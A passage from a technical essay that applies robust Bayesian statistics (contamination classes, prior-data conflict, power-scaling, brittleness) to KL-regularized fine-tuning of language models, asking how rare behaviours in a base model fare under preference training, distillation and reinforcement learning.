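Here $\pi^*(A)$ is the fine-tuned probability of $A$ without contamination, and $A^c$ is the set of responses outside $A$. The quantity $\varepsilon^*$ is $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is nearly $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. $R(A)$ is the largest factor by which fine-tuning multiplies the probability of any response in $A$, and $R(A^c)$ is the largest such factor for responses in $A^c$. For a single response $y$ the factor is $\exp(r(y)/\beta)/Z$, where $Z$ is the normalising sum of the tilted distribution.

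If ordinary responses have zero reward in the one-in-a-million example, $Z$ is 2, $R(A)$ is 500,000 and $R(A^c)$ is 0.5. Contamination of one millionth then gives an upper limit of (0.5 + 0.5)/1.5, or 67%, and a lower limit of 0.5/1.0000005, or just under 50%.

The asymmetry is easier to understand from another formula in the paper. The posterior from a contaminated prior is a mixture of the two posteriors that $\pi_0$ and $Q$ would produce separately, in which the contaminant has weight

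$$\varepsilon_x = \frac{\varepsilon\, Z_Q}{(1-\varepsilon)\,Z + \varepsilon\, Z_Q},$$

where $Z_Q$ is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from $Q$. A contaminant that always shows the behaviour has $Z_Q$ equal to a million, so fine-tuning turns its share of one millionth into a third. A contaminant that never shows it has $Z_Q$ equal to 1, and its share shrinks to half a millionth. Contamination also leaves the behaviour with at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its original probability, so it cannot delete anything. As Sprungk points out, this is why the contamination class is smaller than the set of all priors within total variation distance ε. To lower the fine-tuned rate from 50% to 33%, ordinary text would have to replace half of the reference model's entire distribution.

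The lower limit is this reassuring only if no response outside the class gets a very high reward. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a garbled string 2 units, more than the 1.38 for the wanted behaviour, and the reference model almost never produces that string. At β = 0.1, the string's reward factor is 485 million. If contamination shifts one millionth of the reference model's probability to the string, the wanted behaviour falls from 50% to 0.2%, because the string takes nearly all the probability after fine-tuning. The reward model already had this error, but it had little effect while the reference model almost never produced the string.

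Al-Labadi and Evans relate the size of $R$ to prior–data conflict, in which the evidence favours values that the prior gave very little probability. In one of their examples, the prior for a success rate has an average of 20%. The largest value of $R$ is 1.42 if 3 of 20 trials succeed and 46,396 if 17 do. By Huber's formula, contamination of 1% can raise an event's probability by at most 1.4 percentage points with 3 successes, but from almost nothing to 99.8% with 17.

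The worst case over all possible contaminants can be too pessimistic, so Berger and Berliner also studied restricted classes, such as symmetric contaminants with a single peak. Strings of text have no obvious equivalent of a single peak, but one could restrict $Q$ to text that some other language model would produce. In the running example, mixing in 1% of a model that shows the behaviour once in a thousand responses raises the fine-tuned rate from 50% to 92%, while the worst possible 1% would raise it to 99.99%.

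In all these figures, ε is a share of the response distribution. The corresponding share of pretraining documents could be much larger or smaller, because how much a document changes the responses to a given prompt depends on how the network generalises.

### Bounding the ratio of two priors

A different approach limits how much the relative probabilities of responses can change. Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, use this kind of class, which statisticians call a density ratio class. The analyst picks a lower function $l(y)$ and an upper function $u(y)$. The class contains every distribution that, before rescaling to sum to one, fits between them. Writing $l(A)$ and $u(A)$ for the sums over an event $A$, the event's probability ranges from

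$$\frac{l(A)}{l(A)+u(A^c)} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{u(A)}{u(A)+l(A^c)}.$$

Bayes' rule multiplies both functions by the likelihood, so the posteriors form another density ratio class. The statistician Larry Wasserman proved in 1992 that only density ratio classes keep their form both under Bayes' rule and when the analyst sums over variables that are not of interest.

Setting $l = \pi_0$ and $u = 2\pi_0$ allows the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses to change by at most a factor of two. The odds of any class then also change by at most a factor of two, both before and after fine-tuning. In the example, the fine-tuned rate stays between 33% and 67%. The bound on the odds follows from substituting these values into the theorem, and it holds for every β and for rewards of any size, including rewards that vary within the class. A small total variation distance does not guarantee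 such a bound, because the deletion moves the base model by a distance of only a millionth but changes one ratio by an unlimited factor.

The rate of a rare behaviour in a fine-tuned model can therefore change a lot when the reference probabilities change slightly in total variation, but it changes little when they all change by small ratios. To use this result, a developer needs to know these ratios for rare responses, and may not know them well. Wang and colleagues let the two bounding functions have different shapes, so the limits can be tight for common responses and loose for rare ones. If a developer knows the reference rate of a one-in-a-million behaviour only to within a factor of 100 either way, that rate could be anywhere from one in 100 million to one in 10,000, and the fine-tuned rate could be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

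Bounds on ratios are also harder to satisfy for long responses, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If two models' next-token probabilities differ by no more than 1% in ratio, their probabilities for a 500-token response can still differ by a factor of 145. The typical factor may be much smaller, because differences in opposite directions partly cancel, both across the tokens in a response and across the responses in a class. But models with similar next-token probabilities need not give rare behaviours similar probabilities.

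### Power-scaling

Choosing a class of priors takes judgement, and many statisticians skip it. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose an automatic check. They raise the prior to a power α close to 1 and see how the posterior changes, then do the same with the likelihood. A power above 1 strengthens the prior or likelihood, and a power below 1 weakens it. This scaling never reduces a non-zero probability to zero, so the altered priors keep assumptions similar to the original ones.

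For fine-tuning, raising exp(r/β) to the power α is the same as dividing β by α. Raising the reference model's probabilities to the power α makes its likely responses likelier and its unlikely ones rarer, much as lowering the sampling temperature does. In a simplified calculation that treats the class and its complement as two single outcomes, α = 1.1 gives:

| Reference rate | Reward factor | Fine-tuned rate | With a stronger prior | With a stronger reward | Diagnosis |
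| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 | 90.9% | 90.9% | 92.6% | The reward dominates |
| 10% | 1.1 | 10.9% | 8.9% | 11.0% | The reward is weak |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 50% | 20% | 80% | Prior and reward conflict |

Kallioinen and colleagues would interpret the three patterns in the same way. Researchers usually want a posterior that responds only to the likelihood. If it responds mainly to the prior, the data provide too little evidence. They give the example of a researcher who expects an event to occur about once in 1,000 cases, observes 100 cases and sees none. When the posterior responds strongly to both the prior and the likelihood, and especially when they move its mean in opposite directions, the prior and the data disagree and neither dominates.

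The method found such a disagreement in a real dataset, where the authors predicted body fat from thirteen measurements such as height and wrist size. They gave every coefficient the same prior, and the results looked reasonable. But the wrist coefficient's sensitivity scores were 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood, both above the warning threshold of 0.05. Wrist size varies much less than the other measurements, so the shared prior, though vague for the other coefficients, was restrictive for this one. When the authors scaled the priors to each measurement, the wrist estimate changed from −1.45 to −1.86 and the score for the prior fell to zero.

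Power-scaling takes little compute because it reuses samples from the original posterior and gives each one a new weight. For a fine-tuned model at its optimum, the weight for a change in the prior is $\pi_0(y)^{\alpha-1}$. This requires only the response's log-probability under the reference model, which developers already calculate when they estimate the KL divergence. The weights can vary widely for long responses, though, and a few samples may dominate the estimate. Kallioinen and colleagues smooth the weights and use a built-in check to detect when the result is unreliable.

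The check strengthens or weakens the whole prior at once, so it can't represent the loss of one behaviour while everything else stays the same. Kallioinen and colleagues caution that a model that triggers no warning may still be sensitive to other changes. They also advise against adjusting the prior until the warnings stop. A developer who kept changing β until the test looked stable would have the same problem, because a very small β would make the behaviour's rate look stable while leaving the behaviour just as vulnerable to deletion.

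### Bayesian brittleness

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) suggests a much more general problem. It considers continuous data, such as lengths or temperatures, recorded to finite precision. If the measurements are precise enough, arbitrarily small changes to the statistical model, measured in total variation, can move the posterior estimate anywhere in the range the prior allowed, however many measurements there are. This holds under weak conditions that most standard models with a finite number of parameters satisfy.

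Their simplest example is to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation at 0.5. The original model contains a family of distributions whose means range from near 0 to near 1, and its posterior estimate is 0.5. The altered model is the same, except that all the distributions other than those with means close to 1 have a very narrow gap at 0.5, where their density is a billion times lower. The observation is therefore much more probable under the distributions without the gap, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1. Narrowing the gap makes the two models as similar as one likes, and the estimate still jumps if the measurement is precise enough to fall inside the gap.

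*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) shows that the same problem arises when the analyst specifies only some features of the prior, such as the distributions of the unknown distribution's mean, variance and any finite number of further moments. However many moments are specified, the priors that match those specifications can lead to estimates of the mean anywhere from 0 to 1 once the data are precise enough.

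An obvious objection is that someone has to see the data before constructing these priors. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference–An Update*, agree that brittleness arises this way: the worst prior depends on the data and may give the observed data almost no probability. But Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst cases always depend on the data in this kind of analysis, so the objection would rule out robust Bayesian analysis altogether. They also tried forbidding priors that make the data very improbable. In their example, every distribution in the model must give the data a probability within a factor α of a common value. At α = 1, every distribution gives the data the same probability, so the answer is perfectly robust but nobody learns anything from the data. The upper limit on the posterior estimate is 0.5 at α = 1, 0.8 at α = 2 and 0.99 at α = 10, regardless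 of the number of data points. They conclude that robustness conflicts with the ability to learn.

Sprungk replies that these results depend on how one measures distance. Small changes to the model can cause brittleness when one measures closeness by averaging over all the data that might have occurred, because a narrow gap around the data that did occur then adds almost nothing to the distance. Stability returns if one instead measures closeness at each possible observation, averaging over the prior. Priors that match a finite list of moments are a separate case, because they need not be close to one another in total variation. The conflict between learning and robustness also depends on the distance used. In the running example, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a behaviour by a million, yet a factor-of-two limit on ratios still holds afterwards.

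The theorem about precise measurements does not strictly apply to language models, because the number of responses of limited length is finite, and Owhadi and colleagues accept that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. In their example, someone draws a coin from a bag of 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads, then flips it and gets ten heads in a row. The probability that it is the coin that always lands heads is 91%, and small errors in the number of coins or their fairness barely change this figure. However, each coin had about a 1% chance of being drawn, whereas there are so many possible 500-token responses that nearly all of them have a minute probability, and deleting a great many would barely change the distribution as measured by total variation distance.

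The result about incomplete information is closer to a developer's situation, because benchmark scores describe a base model incompletely, as a list of moments describes a prior. Deleting a one-in-a-million behaviour changes the average score on any test marked from 0 to 1 by at most a millionth on the prompts concerned. Two reference models could therefore have almost identical scores on every benchmark and still differ, after the same fine-tuning, by 50 percentage points in how often they show the behaviour. Comparing log-probabilities is more informative, because a developer can write examples of the behaviour and compute how probable each model makes them, without waiting for either model to produce one. A difference of 0.7 nats means that one model makes the example about twice as probable as the other does. This method covers only the examples someone thought to write, but the behaviour's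 total probability also depends on all the other ways of expressing it.

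## When the wanted behaviour is rare in the base model

When the reward favours a behaviour that the base model almost never shows, the reference distribution conflicts with the reward. Statisticians call the equivalent problem *prior–data conflict*. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) distinguishes it from a faulty statistical model because the remedies differ. A statistical model has to change if no setting of its parameters fits the data, but if some setting fits well and the prior gave it little weight, enough data will outweigh the prior.

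### Checking for conflict

Evans and Moshonov measure how surprising the data are under the prior. Before seeing the data, an analyst combines the prior with the statistical model to calculate the probability of each possible outcome. Once the data are in, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all outcomes that were no more probable than the one observed. In one of their examples, the prior for a success rate has an average of 20% and there are ten trials. One success gives a total of 0.74, which is unremarkable, while nine successes give about 0.0001, a clear sign that the prior and the data conflict.

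For $n$ measurements with variance 1 and average $\bar x$, and a normal prior with mean $\theta_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, the check is

$$2\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\bar x-\theta_0|}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+1/n}}\right)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, a single measurement of 1 gives 0.48. A measurement of 10 gives about 1.5 in a trillion.

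Al-Labadi and Evans found that inferences are more sensitive to the prior when the data conflict with it. They took a normal prior centred on 0.5 and simulated 20 measurements. When the measurements averaged 0.26, the conflict check gave 0.81, and the evidence multiplied the probability of any value by at most 4.7. When they averaged 4.09, the check gave 0.0005, and the largest factor, which is $R$ in Huber's bounds, was 2,097. They conclude that the inferences they study are effectively robust when there is no conflict and may not be when there is. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, caution that the absence of conflict does not guarantee robustness.

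A prior can conflict with the data over one quantity without affecting another. In another example, Al-Labadi and Evans estimated a mean and a variance. Their prior put the variance near 1, but the data had a variance of about 24. The largest factor was 40,485 for the variance and only 4.6 for the mean. Similarly, a base model could suit most of what post-training rewards but conflict with it over a single behaviour, and an overall measure of fit might miss that conflict.

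The Evans–Moshonov check needs a dataset drawn from a statistical model, and fine-tuning has none. One substitute for the dataset is the event "this text is optimal", for which Korbak and colleagues treat the reward as evidence. If the best available response has a reward of zero, the reference model's predicted probability of that event is $\bar Z$, the average that appears in Sprungk's bound. When $\bar Z$ is below one half, it is also the value of the check. $\bar Z$ is 0.17 for the France prompt with its invented rewards, and two in a million for the behaviour that starts at one in a million.

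A low value means that the reference model rarely produces what the reward favours, which doesn't make the reward wrong. It also may not matter. A behaviour that starts at 1% and has a reward factor of a million scores only 0.01 on the check, yet it reaches 99.99% after fine-tuning. Evans and Moshonov ask first whether a conflict exists and then, separately, whether the data are strong enough for the analyst to ignore it. Their usual remedy, collecting more data, isn't available when β is fixed, so a developer has to lower β, widen the reward gap or change the reference model.

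*Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (Chakraborty, Nott and Evans, 2022) uses a different statistic, the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. Developers already track the same quantity during training. The paper compares it with the divergences that typical data would produce under the prior, but a raw figure of 13 nats doesn't show how it compares with typical values. A developer could make a rough comparison between the divergence on prompts about one behaviour and the divergence on other prompts.

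### Light and heavy tails

When prior and evidence conflict, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior's tail. The table gives posterior means for a single measurement with variance 1, under a normal prior with variance 1 and a Cauchy prior with scale 1, both centred on 0:

| Measurement | Normal prior | Cauchy prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.80 |
| 20 | 10 | 19.90 |

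If the measurement is 10, the normal prior gives a posterior centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The prior's centre and the measurement are each seven of these standard deviations from 5, so the analyst ends up confident in a value that neither supports.

The difference comes from the slopes of the log-densities. At a candidate value θ, the measurement pulls the estimate up with strength 10 − θ and the normal prior pulls it down with strength θ, so the two balance at 5. The Cauchy prior pulls down with strength 2θ/(1 + θ²), which never exceeds 1 and is about 0.2 near θ = 10, so it balances the measurement at about 9.8.

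*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of work on this effect. Normal models compromise between conflicting sources, while heavy-tailed models typically favour one source and wholly or partly reject the other as the conflict grows. The rejected source is the one with the heavier tail. If the prior is normal and the measurement error is Cauchy, the posterior mean for a measurement of 10 is 0.2, because the analyst treats the measurement as probably a blunder. O'Hagan and Pericchi note that the proofs cover models much simpler than those in routine use. Gagnon (2021) has since studied how well heavy-tailed priors work in regression.

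Some of this also applies to behaviour that varies by degree, such as answer length. Suppose the reference model's answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 50, and that exp(r/β) is a bell curve of the same width centred on 800 words. The tilted distribution then centres on 550 words, which is 250 fewer than the length the developer rewarded most. The reference model would write an answer of 550 words or more only about three times in ten million.

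Now suppose that one in a billion of the reference model's answers belongs to a second group, which averages 800 words with the same spread. The fine-tuned model then writes answers of about 800 words 99% of the time. A base model has learned from many kinds of writers, so its distribution over a trait may well be a mixture like this one, with heavier tails than a bell curve. Fine-tuning would then be more likely to move the model all the way to the target than to somewhere between the target and the base model's usual behaviour. We can't tell which case applies from ordinary samples, because almost all of them come from the middle of the distribution.

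The analogy fails for behaviour with no halfway point. A model either reports a mistake or doesn't, so if training leaves it "between" the two, it reports some mistakes and not others. For such a behaviour, only its total probability and its reward matter, and "tail" just means that the probability is small.

### The price of a rare target

For an all-or-nothing behaviour, the log-odds identity gives the reward that a developer needs. Raising the behaviour's rate from one in a million to 99% shifts its log-odds from −13.8 to 4.6, a difference of 18.4 nats. At β = 0.1, this takes a reward advantage of 1.84. The KL divergence is smaller, at 13.6 nats. The next table compares other starting rates. Its last column gives the highest rate the behaviour can reach if rewards run only from 0 to 1, as when a program marks responses right or wrong.

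| Reference rate | Log-odds shift to reach 99% | KL divergence (nats) | Advantage needed, β = 0.1 | Highest rate with rewards from 0 to 1, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2 | 4.5 | 0.92 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.8 | 9.1 | 1.38 | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 18.4 | 13.6 | 1.84 | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 25.3 | 20.5 | 2.53 | 0.002% |

The required reward advantage rises slowly as the behaviour gets rarer in the base model. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds 6.9 nats, or 0.69 reward units at β = 0.1. An advantage of 1.84 isn't extreme, since under the Bradley–Terry model it means that raters prefer the behaviour 86% of the time. At β = 0.5, however, the same target requires an advantage of 9.2, which means that raters prefer the behaviour 99.99% of the time.

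A limited reward range limits how much fine-tuning can raise a behaviour's log-odds. If rewards span one unit, the maximum increase is 1/β. At β = 0.1, a behaviour must start with a probability of at least about one in 220 to reach 99%, or about one in 22,000 to reach 50%. To bring a one-in-a-million behaviour to 99%, the developer has to reduce β to 0.054. As with the heavy-tailed measurement error above, if the wanted behaviour is rare enough in the base model, the fine-tuned model will mostly keep the base model's behaviour.

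A limit on KL divergence can still allow a rare behaviour to become common. If a developer stops training at 5 nats from the reference model, a one-in-a-million behaviour can reach 41%, and at 10 nats it can reach 76%. These figures assume that all of the divergence comes from making this behaviour more likely. Developers usually average the divergence over many prompts. If the behaviour can arise on only 1% of those prompts, raising it to 99% there adds just 0.14 nats to the average.

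When the wanted behaviour is rare, fine-tuning can also favour a more common substitute that earns less reward. Suppose the wanted behaviour, such as fully admitting a mistake, starts at a probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1.84, while a half-measure, such as a vague hedge, starts at one in a thousand and earns 1.3. With β = 0.1 and ordinary responses earning zero, the fine-tuned model gives the half-measure 82% of the time and the wanted behaviour 18%. Without the half-measure, the wanted behaviour would have reached 99%. The rise in average reward would not reveal this, because most responses would have improved.

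These figures apply at the optimum. Reaching it is a separate problem, because training may never sample a one-in-a-million response and so may never reward it.

### Distilling before or after preference training

Distillation trains a small model on text that a larger one generates. Developers often do preference training after distillation, because training the small model is cheaper. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) argues that preference training should come first. A distilled model keeps the larger model's common behaviours but loses rare ones, and if the wanted behaviour is among those lost, the small model is a poor reference model for preference training.

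The order of distillation and preference training might matter, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose distillation sharpens the distribution by raising probabilities to the power 1.25, which multiplies log-odds by 1.25. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million would drop to about one in 32 million. If preference training had already raised that probability to 99%, the same distillation would raise it to 99.7%.

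Cha and Cho first tested the idea on points in a plane. The true distribution had eight equal clusters, one of which was the target. A model with six clusters stood in for the larger language model, and they distilled it into a model with three or four. The reward was highest at the target's centre and fell smoothly with distance. They compared the two orders under PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), GRPO and DPO, with 20 random seeds for each setting.

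In the four-cluster case, the larger and smaller models started with almost equal sample plausibility, at −2.272 and −2.270 nats. But recall, the average log-probability that a model gives to points from the true distribution, was −2.01 for the larger model and −2.96 for the smaller. A test of sample quality alone would therefore not have detected what distillation had removed. Target precision, the average log-probability of a model's samples under the target cluster, was −34.8 for the larger model and −51.5 for the smaller. The six-cluster model also produced more than twice as many points in the region of highest reward as the three-cluster model.

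Training the larger model first gave higher reward and target precision in nearly every setting. It also gave more consistent results across seeds in most comparisons, although under DPO on a fixed dataset the results varied about equally with either order. The distilled model's reward soon levelled off, so longer training did not help it catch up. When β was 1 or more, the distilled model sometimes ended with better recall, but it had spread its probability widely without recovering the target.

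The language-model test used SmolLM2, a family of small open models. Cha and Cho sampled ten million texts from the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the prompt "The" and trained a 360-million-parameter model on them. They then distilled that model into one with 135 million parameters, sampling at a temperature of 0.95, which slightly favours likely text. They trained another 135-million-parameter model as the target, at a temperature of 0.8. The reward rose with the probability that the target model assigned to a text, up to a threshold. They ran PPO and DPO with β = 0.7 and three seeds, and chose checkpoints from before the models' output became repetitive.

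Under PPO, aligning before distilling gave higher reward, target precision and recall than distilling before aligning. Even before distillation, the aligned 360-million-parameter model had higher reward and precision than the distilled-then-aligned model. Under DPO, aligning first again gave higher reward and precision, but distilling first gave slightly higher recall.

The language-model result is weaker evidence about rare behaviour than the paper's argument suggests. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 favours text to which the 360-million-parameter model already assigns the highest probability, so the target was common text. Aligning first also meant preference-training a model with more than twice as many parameters, and the extra capacity could account for some of the gain. Cha and Cho list the small models, the noise-free reward and the single prompt as limitations. The cluster experiment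 does test a missing behaviour, but in two dimensions and with a reward that guides the model towards the target from some distance away.

In their theoretical argument, they correctly point out that the KL penalty on a response grows without limit as its reference probability approaches zero. But it grows only logarithmically, so whether it matters depends on the size of β. In their PPO runs on language models, β was 0.7 and the reward could not exceed about 8.5. Under those settings, a behaviour with a starting probability of one in a million could reach at most 15%. At β = 0.1, the same reward range would easily bring it above 99%.

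They argue that DPO's gradient vanishes when the reference model gives the preferred response far less probability than the rejected one. The gradient can vanish during training if β, which sets the strength of the penalty, is large, so therarity of the preferred response in the distilled model is not the only cause. Training normally starts from the reference model, where the gradient is at half its maximum however rare the preferred response is, and the gradient fades only as the model moves away from that starting point. Suppose the preferred response starts a million times less likely than the rejected one. With β = 0.7, the gradient has dropped to about 1% of its initial strength when the preferred response is still 800 times less likely. With β = 0.1, it would stay strong until long after the preferred response had become the more likely of the two.

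### Changing the reference model

Statisticians disagree about whether an analyst may change the prior after seeing the data. Nott and colleagues think it depends on why the prior and the data conflict. If the prior came from an earlier experiment whose results turn out to have been misreported, correcting it is plainly legitimate. A developer has more freedom to change a reference model, because the model is a tool rather than a statement of belief, but the cause still affects which remedy to choose. Aligning before distilling may be enough if distillation removed the behaviour, but if the pretraining text hardly contained it, someone has to add it.

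Supervised examples are the most direct way to raise the rate. If they raise a behaviour from one in a million to 1%, and the developer uses the resulting model as the new reference, the examples supply 9.2 of the 18.4 nats. The remaining shift requires an advantage of 0.92 at β = 0.1. With rewards from 0 to 1, the highest reachable rate rises from 2.2% to 99.5%. A small share of good demonstrations can therefore raise the reachable rate more than a large improvement in the reward. The drawback is that the penalty now also keeps the model close to whatever else it learned from the demonstrations, including their mistakes. Adding suitable documents to pretraining would raise the rate earlier.

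Flattening the whole reference distribution is a blunter remedy. Chakraborty and colleagues search for "weakly informative" priors, which keep some of the original information but produce fewer conflicts. In an example about how often animals die at different doses of a toxin, the original prior gave two coefficients a standard deviation of 1, and their search raised these to about 2.6 and 2.5. Much wider priors were no improvement, because they put most of their probability on death rates close to 0 or 1, which is itself a strong assumption. Raising a language model's temperature carries a similar risk, because garbled strings far outnumber sensible ones. Much of the added probability may go to nonsense, and the reward model may mistakenly score some of it highly.

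A developer can also use several reference models at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the first exact solution for a penalty that is a weighted sum of KL divergences from the fine-tuned model to each reference model. With weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one, the weighted sum equals the divergence from a single combined model plus a constant:

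$$\sum_i \alpha_i D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i) = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) - \log F, \qquad \hat\pi(y)=\frac{1}{F}\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{\alpha_i},$$

where $F$ is the sum that makes $\hat\pi$ a probability distribution. The optimum is therefore the usual tilted distribution with $\hat\pi$ as the reference. Because $\hat\pi$ is a geometric average, any response that one model rules out has zero probability in the combination, however common it is in the others. An ordinary average, $\sum_i \alpha_i \pi_i$, keeps every response that at least one model can give.

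The difference is large for rare behaviours. Suppose one model shows a behaviour 1% of the time, the two models have equal weights, and the reward multiplies the behaviour's odds by a million. If each kind of average serves in turn as the reference for the standard penalty, and the behaviour counts as a single outcome, the results are:

| Second model's rate | Ordinary average | Fine-tuned rate | Geometric average | Fine-tuned rate |
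| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 0.5% | 99.98% | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.5% | 99.98% | 1 in 10 million | 9% |
| 0 | 0.5% | 99.98% | 0 | 0% |

In an ordinary average of two models, the second model can at most halve the behaviour's rate, which lowers its log-probability by 0.7 nats. In a geometric average, the second model's log-odds count for half the total, so a model that almost never shows the behaviour can suppress it. An approximation that Le and colleagues proposed in 2024 suppresses the behaviour even more, because it amounts to a harmonic average. In the first row, it would give a reference rate of two in a million and a fine-tuned rate of 67%. The ordinary average is therefore better for adding a missing behaviour, and the geometric average is better for removing a behaviour that one of the models lacks.

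The ordinary average also arises as an exact solution, when the penalty measures divergence in the other direction, from the reference models to the fine-tuned one. The optimum then has a different form:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\bar\pi(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the ordinary average and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This changes the price of rarity altogether. With a reward advantage of 1.38 and β = 0.1, a behaviour reaches 93% whether its reference rate is 1% or one in a million. The penalty is high when the fine-tuned model abandons something that the reference models often do, but adding something they rarely do costs almost nothing. The results in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* are theorems, without experiments on trained models. Cha and Cho note that developers rarely use this direction of the penalty at scale, because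 it makes training unstable.

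## Whether training can find a rare behaviour

Whether reinforcement learning gets near the tilted distribution depends on how soon the model samples a response worth reinforcing. *Coverage* is the probability a model gives to good responses, which determines how many samples it takes to see one.

### Waiting for the first success

If a model shows a behaviour with probability $p$, the first instance takes $1/p$ samples on average. The chance of at least one instance in $n$ samples is $1-(1-p)^n$:

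| Rate of the behaviour | Chance in 8 samples | Chance in 256 | Chance in 10,000 | Samples for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 92% | almost 100% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 2.5% | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0008% | 0.03% | 1% | 3 million |

Eight attempts per prompt is a common choice in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 mathematics problems, making 20 passes through the set with eight attempts at each problem per pass. That makes 160 attempts per problem and about 1.2 million in total. A behaviour that occurs in one in a million attempts on every prompt would appear about once in the whole run.

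An average success rate can hide how many samples a model needs on hard prompts. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures coverage by averaging $1/p$ over prompts, where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on half the prompts and once in a thousand attempts on the rest. Its average success rate is about 25%, which suggests about four samples per success, but the number of samples needed per success, averaged over prompts, is 501.

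*Best-of-n sampling* involves no training. It draws $n$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward, so with an accurate reward it succeeds as often as the table shows. It can multiply the probability of a response by at most $n$, because the response has to be among the $n$ draws. In the running example, a reward factor of a million brought a one-in-a-million behaviour to 50%. Best-of-n would need about 700,000 samples for every answer to match that. With that many samples, it will also often return a garbled string that has a one-in-a-million probability, if the reward model overrates that string.

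### Why pretraining loss can miss coverage

Developers usually judge pretraining by its loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to held-out text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show that a lower loss does not always mean better results from best-of-n. They propose a different measure, the *coverage profile*:

$$\text{Cov}_N = P_{y \sim \pi_D}\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

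Here $\pi_D$ is the distribution of the pretraining data and $\hat\pi$ is the model. The profile is the share of responses in the data that are at least $N$ times rarer under the model than in the data, so lower is better. If we replace $\pi_D$ with a distribution of successful responses, the profile roughly measures how far best-of-n falls short of that distribution when $n$ is about $N$.

Loss depends on the average of the log of that ratio, while coverage depends on its tail. For example, a hypothetical model A makes every response in the data 148 times too rare, a gap of 5 nats, and puts the rest of its probability on nonsense. Model B matches the data exactly on 99% of responses but makes the other 1% rarer by 100 nats. B has the lower loss, because its KL divergence from the data is 1 nat and A's is 5. But in 256 samples, A has a fair chance of producing any given response that is about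 as common in the data as a typical answer from a small set of good ones. B will practically never produce anything from the 1% it makes rarer, so A is the better starting point if the wanted behaviour is in that 1%.

Chen, Huang and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task. KL divergence fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did when $N$ was large.

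Their main theorem is more encouraging about pretraining. They prove that the uncovered share shrinks as the number of training examples grows, largely regardless of response length, and that it can shrink faster for larger $N$. Next-token training therefore improves coverage faster than the KL divergence suggests. The KL divergence over a whole response can grow in proportion to its length, which would make guarantees based on loss useless for long responses.

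The guarantee is weakest for rare behaviour. In the theory's simplest example, the data distribution has two outcomes, one of them rare. If the training set happens to contain no examples of the rare outcome, the model gives it zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the coverage profile still looks good because the missing outcome is such a small share of the distribution. A model could miss a one-in-a-million behaviour in the same way. The theory also assumes that the data contain good responses at a reasonable rate. If 10% of the data's responses to a prompt are correct, an uncovered share of ε can become a failure rate of 10ε. If only one in a million were correct, ε would be multiplied by a million instead of 10.

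### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out what coverage means for reinforcement learning itself. They study a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns and each prompt has exactly one correct response. If the base model gives that response probability α, a version of policy gradient can raise it to 1 − ε with a number of reward queries that grows as

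$$\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term for how clearly the correct tokens stand out from the others. The 1/α is the familiar wait for a first success. They also prove that, in the worst case, no other algorithm could do substantially better.

A long response can make α extremely small. If each of $N$ positions has $k$ possible tokens, random guessing finds the correct response with probability $k^{-N}$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call a prompt "off support" when the base model does little better than random guessing, even if its probability of success isn't zero. For these prompts, training with a reward for complete success may require exponentially many queries in the length of the response. With 10 options at each of 20 positions, that would be on the order of $10^{20}$ queries. In the worst case, better pretraining algorithms don't avoid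 this exponential growth unless there are enough labelled examples for pretraining alone to almost solve the task.

A *process reward* checks the response after every token, so training can find the correct tokens one at a time. The number of queries then grows in proportion to the length of the response and, at worst, to the number of options per token. In the same example, it falls to on the order of 200, before accounting for the other factors.

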